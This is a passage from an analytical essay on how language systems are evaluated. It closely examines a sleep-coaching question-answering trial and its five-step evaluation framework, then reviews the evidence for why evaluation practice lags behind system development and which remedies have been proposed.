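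The first step is meant to cover extrinsic evaluation, but it only requires researchers to name the system's purpose. None of the other four steps requires them to measure whether the system achieves it. A team could say its consultation program is meant to save doctors time, have doctors rate the notes for accuracy and completeness, and finish all five steps without measuring how long the doctors' work takes.

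### The system and its users

The program in the trial is extractive, meaning it copies a short phrase from a stored text instead of composing an answer. *Building Extractive Question Answering System to Support Human-AI Health Coaching Model* (Bojic, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team collected 7,005 passages about sleep and 5,000 labels from experts, and used them to train the program's two models. Both are of the BERT type, an older kind of language model that analyses text but does not chat. The first model finds a passage that seems to fit the question, and the second picks out the phrase that answers it.

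Both versions of the system matched the expert's answer exactly less often than the baseline did. The first version matched it on 24% of test questions and an improved version on 28%, compared with 30% for the baseline, which combined an ordinary search method with a general-purpose BERT model. When people compared answers to questions that university students had asked, the first version outperformed the baseline in almost 40% of cases. The team took this as evidence in favour of their system. But a system can win 40% of comparisons and still lose more than it wins, so the figure doesn't show which did better without the number of ties.

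The team tested the improved version in a four-week pilot trial. Ten graduates of a health coaching course each coached three students in weekly 30-minute sessions by text message. When a student asked a factual question, the coach could put it to the program, then use the answer, change it or ignore it. The team saved the coaches' questions and the program's answers, which came to 387 unique pairs, or about three for each of the 120 scheduled sessions. The coaches rated the pairs after the trial ended.

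The trial did not include the baseline, so its results show how often this program gave good answers but not whether the training was worth the effort.

### What counted as a good question

Each question went through five checks, and a coach stopped at the first one it failed:

| Check | Judged | Passed | A question that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a topic the passages cover | 387 | 383 | "Food nutrition tips" |
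| Factoid | 383 | 335 | "Can you exercise before sleeping?" |
| Answerable | 335 | 327 | "How long should I be awake during sleep?" |
| No spelling mistakes | 327 | 321 | "How long before bedtime shld i stop screentime?" |
| No grammar mistakes | 321 | 247 | "Why wake up during night?" |

In this scheme, a factoid question starts with a word such as "who", "when" or "how" and asks for a fact that fits in a short text. The 247 questions that passed every check (64%) counted as good. The coaches also rated 155 of these as easy, 74 as medium and 18 as hard. Difficulty depended on how closely a reader would have to study the passage to find the answer, so the ratings partly reflect the passage rather than the question.

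Of the 140 bad questions, 74 (53%) failed only on grammar. It's hard to believe that all of these were poor inputs. "Why wake up during night?" is easy to understand, and the missing "the" may not matter much to the program either.

Forty-eight questions failed the factoid check. One of them, "Can you exercise before sleeping?", is correct English and a sensible question for a student to ask. It failed because the program was built for questions that can be answered with a phrase copied from the passages, and "yes, but not too late" may not appear in them. The coaches had been told how to phrase their questions, and Bojic and colleagues write that the ratings let them check whether the coaches had followed those instructions.

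Such questions were poor inputs for this program, so the 36% of questions classed as bad doesn't measure how badly people ask things. Many of the 48 bad questions would have counted as good, with the same wording, if the program could have handled yes-or-no questions.

### What counted as a good answer

The sequence for answers was more complicated because the coaches could see both the short answer and the passage it came from, which the team calls the explanation. A coach first decided whether the short answer was clear and, if so, whether it answered the question. If it failed either test, the coach checked whether the passage answered the question. If the short answer or the passage passed, the coach rated its clinical accuracy on three levels and then judged whether it was useful.

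One coach asked when melatonin, a hormone that makes people sleepy, reaches its peak. The program replied with a phrase about what melatonin does. The passage behind the answer explained that the body releases melatonin after the sun goes down. The team gives this as an example of an unclear answer with a relevant passage. A strict judge might have rated the passage irrelevant, since it describes what triggers the release and not when the level is highest.

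So an answer could fail at the first check and still end up good, which departs from the framework's own rule that evaluation stops when any criterion is unsatisfactory. The published counts show that this happened often:

| Short answers | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 387 |
| Clear | 230 |
| Clear and relevant | 146 |
| Clear, relevant and at least partly accurate | 144 |

The study still reports 191 good answers (49.4%) and describes them as clear, relevant, clinically accurate and useful. Only 144 short answers could have met that description, so at least 47 of the 191 must have been counted as good because of the passage.

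The true number may be much higher, because some of the 144 were probably not useful. The study reports that 113 passages were relevant and at least partly accurate where the short answer had failed. If all of those were useful, only 78 short answers were good on their own. The program therefore produced a good short answer between 20% and 37% of the time. The 49.4% figure is the share of questions for which it found something useful, even if that was a paragraph the coach had to read in the middle of a text conversation.

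The study is slightly inconsistent about how many unclear answers had a relevant passage, reporting first 89 and then 116. The additional 27 are probably answers that were clear but irrelevant, with passages that did contain what the coach wanted. If so, in 125 of the 196 bad answers neither the phrase nor the passage answered the question, and in five the information was clinically inaccurate. The remaining 66 mostly failed on usefulness, though some may have failed because they were only partly accurate.

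The accuracy check eliminated almost nothing because the program can only copy from texts the team had selected. It would matter far more for a chatbot that composes its own answers. The developers had more to gain from helping the program find the right passage.

### Did good questions get better answers?

Having a verdict on both sides of each pair allowed the team to test whether they were related:

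| | Good question | Bad question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 132 | 59 | 191 |
| Bad answer | 115 | 81 | 196 |
| Total | 247 | 140 | 387 |

Good questions got good answers 53.4% of the time and bad questions 42.1% of the time, a difference of about 11 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain this, suppose the quality of the question made no difference. The 191 good answers would then be spread evenly, and 191 × 247/387 = 121.9 of them would follow good questions. The actual number was 132, about 10.1 more, and each of the other three cells is off by the same amount. The chi-squared statistic squares these gaps, divides each by the expected count and adds them up:

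10.1² × (1/121.9 + 1/69.1 + 1/125.1 + 1/70.9) ≈ 4.56

If questions and answers were unrelated and all the pairs were independent, a value at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

The association is weak, though the p-value doesn't measure its strength. A common measure of strength for this kind of table is phi, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 when one verdict completely determines the other. Here phi is the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of pairs, √(4.56/387), or about 0.11. The 95% interval for the 11-point difference is wide, from about 1 to 22 points.

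Bad questions can't explain most of the program's bad answers, because 115 of the 196 bad answers followed good questions. If bad questions had led to good answers as often as good questions did, the share of good answers would have risen from 49% to 53%.

Giving each question a single verdict may obscure a stronger relationship between question quality and answer quality. Suppose grammar mistakes did no harm, and the 74 ungrammatical questions got good answers as often as the good questions did, 53.4% of the time. That would account for about 40 good answers and leave only 19 for the other 66 bad questions, or 29%. In that case developers should focus on off-topic and yes-or-no questions rather than grammar. But the table is just as consistent with the opposite, in which the other 66 did as well as the good questions and the ungrammatical ones got good answers only 32% of the time.

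The coaches recorded where each question failed, so the team must have the data to settle this. A table of answer quality by type of failure would have been more informative than the chi-squared test.

The trial shows that rating inputs is feasible, and it found a modest association in a setting where trained coaches wrote the questions. I think this supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bojic and colleagues draw, which is that their results underscore the need to evaluate inputs as well as outputs. The case for rating inputs rests more on studies such as the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, where untrained users often left out symptoms that mattered.

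### The coaches as judges

Under the framework, evaluators should be independent of the testers. In the trial, ten coaches used the program and ten rated it, apparently the same people. The study does not report how the pairs were assigned, so some coaches may have rated their own questions. A coach who remembers what a client wanted to know could easily forgive a badly worded question, or find an answer clear because they had already worked out what it meant.

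In at least 26 pairs, and possibly many more, one coach must have rated the question and another the answer. One coach rated 7 questions but 23 answers, and another rated 42 questions but 36 answers. If each coach had rated both halves of the same pairs, each coach's two totals would match.

This matters for the association between questions and answers, because a difference between judges can produce one where none exists. Suppose a lenient coach and a strict coach each rate 50 pairs:

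| | Good questions with good answers | Bad questions with good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient coach | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Strict coach | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Both | 30 of 60 (50%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |

Neither coach's ratings show a connection between the quality of the question and the quality of the answer. Yet in the combined figures, good questions do better by 12.5 points, slightly more than in the real trial. The researchers could have ruled out this explanation for their result by comparing good and bad questions within each coach's ratings, or by always having different people rate a question and its answer.

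Even without such a bias, 387 pairs from ten coaches contain less information than 387 pairs that each come from a different person. A coach who writes clumsy questions will do so repeatedly, and may also have clients who ask about the same few topics, but the chi-squared test treats every pair as independent. The statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a correction that lowered it by 16% would make the result non-significant.

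It is also impossible to tell how reliable the individual ratings were. The coaches' totals add up to exactly 387 questions and 387 answers, which suggests that each item had a single judge. If so, the team had no second ratings from which to calculate inter-annotator agreement, a measure their own review found in only a third of papers.

A measure of agreement between the coaches would have been useful, because they seem to have worked very differently. One spent an average of 7 seconds on each answer, and another spent 134. Breaks may explain some of the slow times, but 7 seconds is not long to read an answer, and perhaps a passage as well, and decide whether the information is clear, relevant, clinically accurate and useful.

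### How much work did stopping early save?

Adding up the questions that reached each check gives 387 + 383 + 335 + 327 + 321 = 1,753 judgements. Without early stopping, the coaches would have made 5 × 387 = 1,935, so the sequence saved 182 judgements, or about 9%. (This leaves out the difficulty rating, which was not a pass-or-fail check.)

The saving is small because more than half of the failures came at the last check, when there were no checks left to skip. Checking grammar first would have saved more. If the five checks were independent and kept the same pass rates, running them in the order grammar, factoid, answerability, spelling and relevance would have taken about 1,450 judgements, a saving of 25%. But nobody would have learned whether an ungrammatical question was also off-topic, which for this program is more useful to know than whether the question was grammatical.

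The rating took little time, so early stopping could not save much. Multiplying each coach's average time by the number of items they rated gives about 2.2 hours for all the questions and 4 hours for all the answers. If every judgement took equally long, early stopping saved the ten coaches a total of roughly 14 minutes on the questions. The saving would matter more in a large evaluation, or in one where the later checks are slow, such as comparing a consultation note with a recording.

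The trial did not measure how much time this saved, because it had no comparison group. To find out, the team would need a second group of evaluators who answered every question about every item.

Early stopping is more complicated for answers. When a short answer failed, the coach had to read an extra text, so a bad answer could take longer to judge than a good one.

### Did the program help the coaches or their clients?

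Only the coaches' ratings of usefulness come close to measuring the system's effect on a task, although the study calls its ratings extrinsic. The coaches' ratings are still opinions, given after the sessions had ended. The data do not show which answers the coaches passed on to a client, rewrote or ignored, although that would have been natural to record.

The program was supposed to help coaches reply faster and with better evidence. The study claims that using it improves response time, but reports no response times.

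The team published the trial's results on sleep separately in 2024. They had randomly assigned 30 students to coaching supported by the program and 29 to a control group. After four weeks, the groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about sleep quality. Fitbit trackers recorded about 32 more minutes of sleep in the coached group (95% interval 6 to 59), though most of the other measures showed no significant difference. The students also knew which group they were in.

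Even a large improvement in sleep would not have shown that the program worked, because the control group used the program too. Bojic and colleagues explain in their paper on building the system that control participants put their questions to it directly, without a coach. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a coach to the program. To measure whether the program helps coaches, the researchers would have had to provide it to only some coaches or in only some sessions.

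The second option would have been practical. The team could have split 120 sessions at random, 60 with the program and 60 without, and compared how long coaches took to answer factual questions and how many answers an outside expert found correct. If the sessions are independent, this comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It would miss a smaller benefit, but it would have directly tested whether the program served the purpose the team defined in their first step.

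The coaches' feedback was less flattering than the 49.4%, though compatible with it. They liked the idea of having factual, evidence-based answers available. In practice, irrelevant answers and answers with too little detail sometimes interrupted the flow of a session, and the coaches asked for better retrieval and a choice of several answers. Rating each answer on its own can't capture these interruptions. About half the answers were good, but a coach with a client waiting can't know in advance whether the next one will be.

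Bojic and colleagues also mention plans to analyse 5,000 questions from the trial, far more than the 387 in the evaluation. Most of the rest presumably came from the control group, the students who used the program alone. These students were the intended beneficiaries and, unlike the coaches, had not completed a coaching course, so their questions would be a better guide to what ordinary users type.

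### What came after the trial

The same research group soon moved on to generative models. *Advancing health coaching* (2024) took 100 client questions and the coaches' replies from a pilot randomised trial, apparently this one, and had Llama 2, a small open language model, answer the same questions with the help of retrieved documents. Experts, lay people and GPT-4 judged 90 of the pairs of replies and chose the model's reply over the coach's in 155 of 249 comparisons (62%).

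The comparison with coaches improves on the earlier evaluation, which did not compare the program with anything. The study also used some of the pairs to check agreement between its human judges. Otherwise, its design was conventional. The judges scored each reply separately on five-point scales for accuracy, readability, helpfulness, empathy and likelihood of harm, and both of their tasks concerned the replies rather than the questions.

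Their answers also show why researchers need to specify what they mean by "helpful". Lay people rated the model's replies significantly more helpful than the coaches', while the experts saw no clear difference. Neither group had asked the questions, and no client acted on the model's advice.

The 2023 trial appears to be the only published test of the five-step framework. The framework's designers ran the trial themselves, on a type of system that chatbots have since largely replaced. The question checks would need rewriting for a chatbot, which can handle yes-or-no questions and most spelling mistakes but may go wrong when the user leaves out a symptom.

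## Why does evaluation practice lag behind system development?

Like the sleep-coaching program, some evaluation methods have become outdated. Antoine (2026) argues in *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks* that researchers still rely on an approach that suited programs with one narrow task, comparing each output with a reference answer and reducing the results to a single score. This worked for a program that only marked company names, because an annotator could mark the correct names in advance. Users can now ask a language model to read a long financial report, find the companies in it, pick out the important figures and turn them into slides with charts. Two competent experts would probably choose different figures and draw different charts, so no single reference could show whether the model had done well.

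Researchers also use old metrics for new purposes. ROUGE, a metric related to BLEU, suited short news summaries, where a good output usually resembled the reference. According to Antoine, researchers now also report it as evidence that a model's output is factually correct, although an output with a dangerous error can score high on ROUGE, as it can on BLEU.

The way people use language systems has changed faster than the way researchers evaluate them. People now hold long conversations with a system or give it a whole task, while most studies still evaluate one output at a time.

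### How evaluation has changed since 1990

Practice has nevertheless changed a great deal. Reiter found that none of the 25 papers at a 1990 conference on text generation tested a hypothesis quantitatively. Researchers argued that their method handled some feature of language better, or that it made grammars easier to build. By 2000, papers at the same conference used a mixture of metrics, human ratings and task-based tests. By 2010, many were entries in shared tasks, where several teams run their systems on the same data and the organisers score them in the same way. In 2020, both of the conference's best-paper awards went to papers about evaluation. Reviewers now expect an experiment, though Reiter says the quality of these experiments varies.

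Researchers did not always get closer to users as the field changed. Around 2000, ACL published some complex task-based evaluations, but by 2010 even human ratings were unusual there.

Reiter's history samples one specialist conference every ten years, so it is only a rough outline, but it suggests that researchers in this field can change how they evaluate. The rise of LLM judges since 2023 shows that they can also change quickly. Unlike a trial in a clinic, an LLM judge is cheap, needs no users and scores every output, so a team can adopt one without changing the rest of its work.

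### Do researchers discuss usefulness less than before?

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on how to evaluate language systems. Of these, 192 came from the ACL Anthology and 65 from the wider field of machine learning. The researchers grouped the problems they raise into 22 recurring concerns, such as errors in test data, unreliable human judges and misused statistical tests. Language models tagged each paper with the concerns it addressed, and the researchers checked every paper's tags.

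They call one of the concerns "downstream validity". It covers papers that ask whether a better score on a metric leads to better performance on a task or any other practical benefit. The share of papers on this concern fell, while some others rose:

| Concern | 1981–2021 (177 papers) | 2022–2024 (80 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream validity | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| Human evaluation | 11.9% | 12.5% |
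| Reproducibility | 1.7% | 15.0% |
| Metrics that favour certain models | 0.6% | 7.5% |

The count in the first row falls from 15 papers to two. If the 17 papers were scattered at random over the whole collection, two or fewer would land in the later period about 6% of the time, so the fall could be chance. The later period is also much shorter. Fifteen papers in 41 years is about one every three years, so two in three years is a higher rate. Downstream validity's share of papers fell mainly because researchers published so much more about other problems.

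Dhar and colleagues aimed for a representative collection of papers rather than a complete one, so the yearly rates are rough. They also counted papers about evaluation methods rather than evaluations themselves, so their result suggests that usefulness has become a smaller part of the debate but cannot show whether fewer researchers test it.

### How well supported are the proposed causes?

Researchers have proposed at least seven reasons for the lag. Nobody has measured how much any of them contributes, and the available support varies:

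| Proposed cause | Support |
|---|---|
| Cost and time | Reported by researchers in surveys |
| Need for a partner who can deploy the system | Reported by researchers in surveys |
| Lack of training | Reported by researchers informally |
| Tradition of shared test sets | Conjectured |
| Publication pressure and reviewers' priorities | Reported by researchers in surveys |
| Habit in choosing metrics | Reported by researchers in surveys |
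| Models replaced before a trial appears | Delay measured, its effect on researchers conjectured |

Most of the survey evidence comes from two studies. In one, *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who build or study text-generation systems and surveyed 61, about half of them academics. They recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and describe their percentages as only indicative.

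The second study, *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2023), collected answers from 72 people, most of them academics. An error analysis sorts the mistakes in a system's outputs into categories and counts them. It doesn't measure usefulness, but like a user trial it takes far more work than computing a metric. Error analyses are also uncommon. Earlier surveys found them in about 11% of papers from specialist text-generation conferences and 23% of papers from a wider set of venues in 2021.

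### Cost and time

Van Miltenburg and colleagues asked what would make people more likely to carry out an error analysis. Many participants skipped this question, and about 32 answered each part:

| "I would be more likely to if..." | Agreed | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I had more time | 26 | 16 |
| I had more money | 24 | 15 |
| Reviewers paid more attention to error analyses | 24 | 15 |
| I could use an existing list of error types | 23 | 12 |
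| I had more collaborators | 22 | 12 |
| There were dedicated annotation tools | 20 | 10 |
| Annotators were available | 20 | 7 |
| There were a template for crowdsourcing | 19 | 8 |
| Page limits were higher | 16 | 4 |

(The first column of numbers includes everyone in the second.)

The researchers single out time, money and reviewers' attention as the main barriers. But at least half of the respondents agreed with each statement, as one might expect when every statement offers help. The differences among the top five statements are also too small to rank them with so few respondents.

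In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 50% of respondents ranked expert annotators among the three resources that most limited their evaluations, and 37% ranked the cost of crowdsourcing. Relevant datasets were the most common choice, at 59%.

Cost may explain the shortage of trials, which can take years, but it doesn't explain why researchers leave out quick, inexpensive steps. A statistical test takes minutes, yet only 16% of the papers in the 2023 scoping review included one. In the sleep-coaching trial, the coaches needed about 2.2 hours in total to rate all 387 questions, so money is unlikely to be the main reason that researchers don't rate inputs.

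### Access to users

A university team that wants to measure a system's effect in a clinic needs a clinic that will install it. Reiter lists this among the practical barriers and suggests it may explain why most published impact evaluations appear in industry tracks. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents ranked the ability to deploy a system among their three most limiting resources.

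In the same survey, only 12% of academics evaluated systems with users in deployed settings, compared with 46% of everyone else. With about 30 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. But even outside universities, fewer than half did it, so access to users isn't enough to ensure that systems are evaluated this way.

Some researchers don't have users in mind. Among academics, 39% had no plans to deploy their system, and one interviewee said of users, "usually I try not to think about" them. The lack of a partner isn't what stops these researchers from doing an impact evaluation. Some may be doing early or theoretical work, for which Reiter would not expect an impact evaluation.

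### Training and the tradition of shared test sets

Many researchers and doctoral students have told Reiter that they don't know how to evaluate impact, because nobody taught them and they had not thought about it before. This is anecdotal, but van Miltenburg and colleagues found something similar for error analysis. Of 23 people who had carried one out, 13 felt they had lacked resources or reference material, though 22 of the 23 would consider doing another.

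Reiter also suspects a deeper cultural cause. Machine learning has strongly influenced the field, and machine learning researchers usually compare systems on a shared test set. Reiter tentatively traces this practice to the "common task method" of DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which competing teams work on the same problem with the same data. Reiter credits test-set evaluation with driving progress in speech recognition and machine translation, and it also lets a small team show that its system is better without finding any users.

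Researchers can't measure a system's impact by running it on a shared dataset. They can run ten consultation programs on the same 57 recordings and rank them, but in a working clinic each consultation happens once, with one program, so each program is used with different patients. Researchers can randomise which program a doctor uses, but they then need many consultations to average out the differences between patients. A later team also can't add an eleventh program to the comparison by running it on the same consultations.

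This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because almost everyone in the field shares the tradition. Medical researchers are a loose comparison group. They run trials of language systems more often, but they also work with patients and hospitals and answer to regulators, so the difference may not come from culture.

### Publication pressure and reviewers

In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper, and 59% wanted to report to a research community. Even among respondents outside academia, 63% named a paper as a goal. Respondents could name several goals, but later writers sometimes overstate the first figure as 77% who evaluate primarily for papers.

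Researchers who write for reviewers have a reason to use measures that reviewers already know. One interviewee said reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks the team had run. Reiter writes that researchers feel pressure to publish many papers, while reviewers often show little interest in whether a metric is valid or an experiment rigorous. Antoine says that problems without an easily comparable score are harder to justify in a publication, so researchers reshape the problems to produce one.

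However, reviewers in this field are themselves researchers, and 25 of 30 respondents to a survey by van Miltenburg and colleagues agreed that a conference paper presenting a new system should include an error analysis. If most reviewers held that view, authors would have little reason to complain that reviewers ignore such work. The most likely explanation for this mismatch is that people who value error analysis were more willing to answer a survey about it, as van Miltenburg and colleagues warn. Reviewers may also apply lower standards when they have several papers to finish before a deadline.

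No one appears to have measured whether a trial with users improves a paper's chance of acceptance. Conferences hold the submissions and decisions needed to find out. A fair comparison would have to account for differences between teams, since those that can afford a trial may write better papers in other respects.

### Habit in choosing metrics

Zhou and colleagues asked people what guided their evaluations, and 55% ranked existing standards and practices among their top three considerations. Only 29% included how well a system kept performing once deployed. Among academics, the figures were 67% and 12%.

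Habit also affects which systems people evaluate. Of the respondents who used crowdworkers, 47% said they always or often did so only for systems that had scored well on automatic metrics. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a program that writes consultation notes and sends the three with the highest BLEU scores to doctors. A version that writes safe notes in unusual words may score too low to reach them. The doctors' ratings can show which of the three is best, but not whether the team discarded a better one.

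Researchers may choose a familiar metric deliberately, because it lets them compare their results with earlier ones. Only half of respondents agreed that automatic metrics were a reliable way to assess text-generation systems, though 85% used them always or often. The rapid spread of LLM judges suggests that researchers will replace their usual methods, or at least add to them, when a new one is easy to use.

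### Are models replaced too quickly?

Delay is the only proposed cause that researchers have measured on a large scale. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. For each record that named a model, the paper calculated the time from the release of the newest model named to the record's publication. The average rose from about four months at the start of the period to about 18 months at the end. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families. They are switching to newer models, but too slowly to stop the delay from growing.

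The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit, found a similar gap, though its sample was chosen by hand. The newest model named in each paper was a median of 395 days old in 25 journal articles and 56 days old in 14 preprints.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because the researchers who run them choose older models, not because trials take longer to run and publish. In their data, 62% of trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials lagged no further behind than other studies.

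These results don't rule out the simplest explanation, which is that models go out of date while trials are being run and published. Suppose a team starts a trial in early 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and publishes it in 2025. The study then counts as a trial of a discontinued model family, even though the model was recent when the team chose it.

The comparison among current families has two further weaknesses. It includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues seem to date a family by its latest release. That would make a trial of an early Claude model look almost up to date, however long the trial took.

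In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to separate the choice of model from the publication delay. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the models tested in thousands of papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

Most papers don't state when they ran their tests, however, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from the estimates, though papers that give dates may also be more careful in other ways. Publication delay can't explain the remaining gap, which suggests that researchers often test weaker models when better ones exist. Price or access might explain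 this, but the study did not examine researchers' reasons.

It is also unknown whether the fast replacement of models discourages trials. A researcher might reasonably hesitate to spend two years testing a model that few people will use by the end. But some findings still apply after a model is replaced. By the time the trial by Bean and colleagues appeared in a journal, newer models had replaced all three it tested, but people may still ignore a correct suggestion from a better chatbot. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model partway through. This would keep the trial current but leave fewer participants for each model and make the results harder to interpret.

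### What product teams do

Companies that sell language systems already have users and don't need to please reviewers. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Seventeen described collecting feedback from users, 15 worked with experts, and 12 began with "vibe checks", informally trying the system to judge whether its answers seemed right.

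User feedback is much more common here than in published research, which suggests that part of the lag is in what researchers publish. But a thumbs-up button doesn't measure whether a product saves anyone time. One participant, who worked on legal research, found such feedback of little use because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the button doesn't show which.

Seventeen of the 19 also had trouble turning their results into improvements. When a young woman testing one team's chatbot found it patronising, the team accepted this but could not tell whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or the flow of the conversation. Another participant asked what the team would do if the source documents supported only half of an answer's content. The best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends".

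This difficulty may also contribute to the lag. It could reduce demand for impact evaluation in particular, because developers can't work out what to fix from an outcome such as minutes saved.

The 19 people interviewed in early 2025 can't represent a whole industry. Some of them found academic research unhelpful. One complained that published evaluation frameworks were all academic and untested in products, so her team built its own. The five-step framework by Bojic and colleagues probably wouldn't have changed her mind, because it has been tried only once, by its own designers.

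### Has anyone shown that the remedies work?

Reiter proposes tutorials and talks on impact evaluation, but nobody appears to have tested whether they lead to more such evaluations. Training could help researchers who want to run a trial but don't know how, though it would do little for those who only lack a clinic to work with.

Reiter also suggests special conference tracks. Most published impact evaluations appear in existing industry tracks, which is weak evidence that special tracks would help. But companies are more likely to have impact data wherever they publish, and when Reiter read the abstracts from one industry track, he found no such data for 92% of the papers. A track that accepted only papers with impact data would be a stronger incentive, but it has not been tested.

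Rewards have a somewhat better record, though only for other practices. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a psychology study in which researchers shared data and materials more often after a journal introduced badges for doing so. The NAACL conference offered similar badges for reproducibility in 2022, and over a quarter of accepted papers earned at least one. That figure doesn't show that the badges changed anything, because there is no count of how many papers would have qualified anyway. Uploading existing code is also much easier than running a trial.

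Funders could address cost and access. Reiter proposes grants that require an impact evaluation, perhaps starting in medicine. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to current models and to require researchers to report exactly which model and settings they used. Neither proposal comes with evidence from a funder that has tried it.

Researchers have studied checklists more than any other remedy. Conferences ask authors who submit a paper to answer questions such as whether they report the size of their test set. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed the answers for several conferences and found that reporting was higher than before the checklist, which it treats as evidence of a "possible increase". A majority of reviewers called the checklist useful. But at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, only 34% of reviewers in 2019 said that the answers had helped them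 evaluate a submission, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

At EMNLP 2021, papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, except those that answered "yes" to every question. The analysts suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without considering the questions. The pattern doesn't prove that the checklist improved papers, since careful researchers would probably have written better ones anyway.

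Medical researchers may not always follow reporting guidelines. CONSORT-AI, a set of guidelines for clinical trials of AI, requires them to state which version of the system they tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found the version or similarly precise information for only half of the randomised trials that named a model. The true share is probably higher, because they appear to have searched only titles and abstracts, which can omit details given in the full paper. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models, but 21.2% of full papers, stated whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

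The main checklists for authors, those of ACL and NeurIPS, don't yet include a question about whether a better score brings any practical benefit. Dhar and colleagues compared their 22 concerns with the questions on both checklists. The ACL checklist covers eight of the concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six of those eight. Both include questions about human participants, but these are about matters such as the instructions people received and how much they were paid.

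Adding a question about practical benefit to review forms would take little effort. Van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no study on whether review forms change what researchers submit, and they suggest comparing papers from before and after a form changes. If a conference added the question, this comparison could show whether more teams ran trials with users or most just answered "no".

Buyers may have more influence than conferences. Someone involved in assessing AI systems for part of Britain's National Health Service told Reiter that a major barrier to deploying these systems was the lack of proper effectiveness evaluations, ideally randomised trials. A company that wants to sell to such a buyer has a reason to pay for a trial, and it already has the system to test. But it also has a reason to withhold disappointing results, unless the buyer insists on publication.
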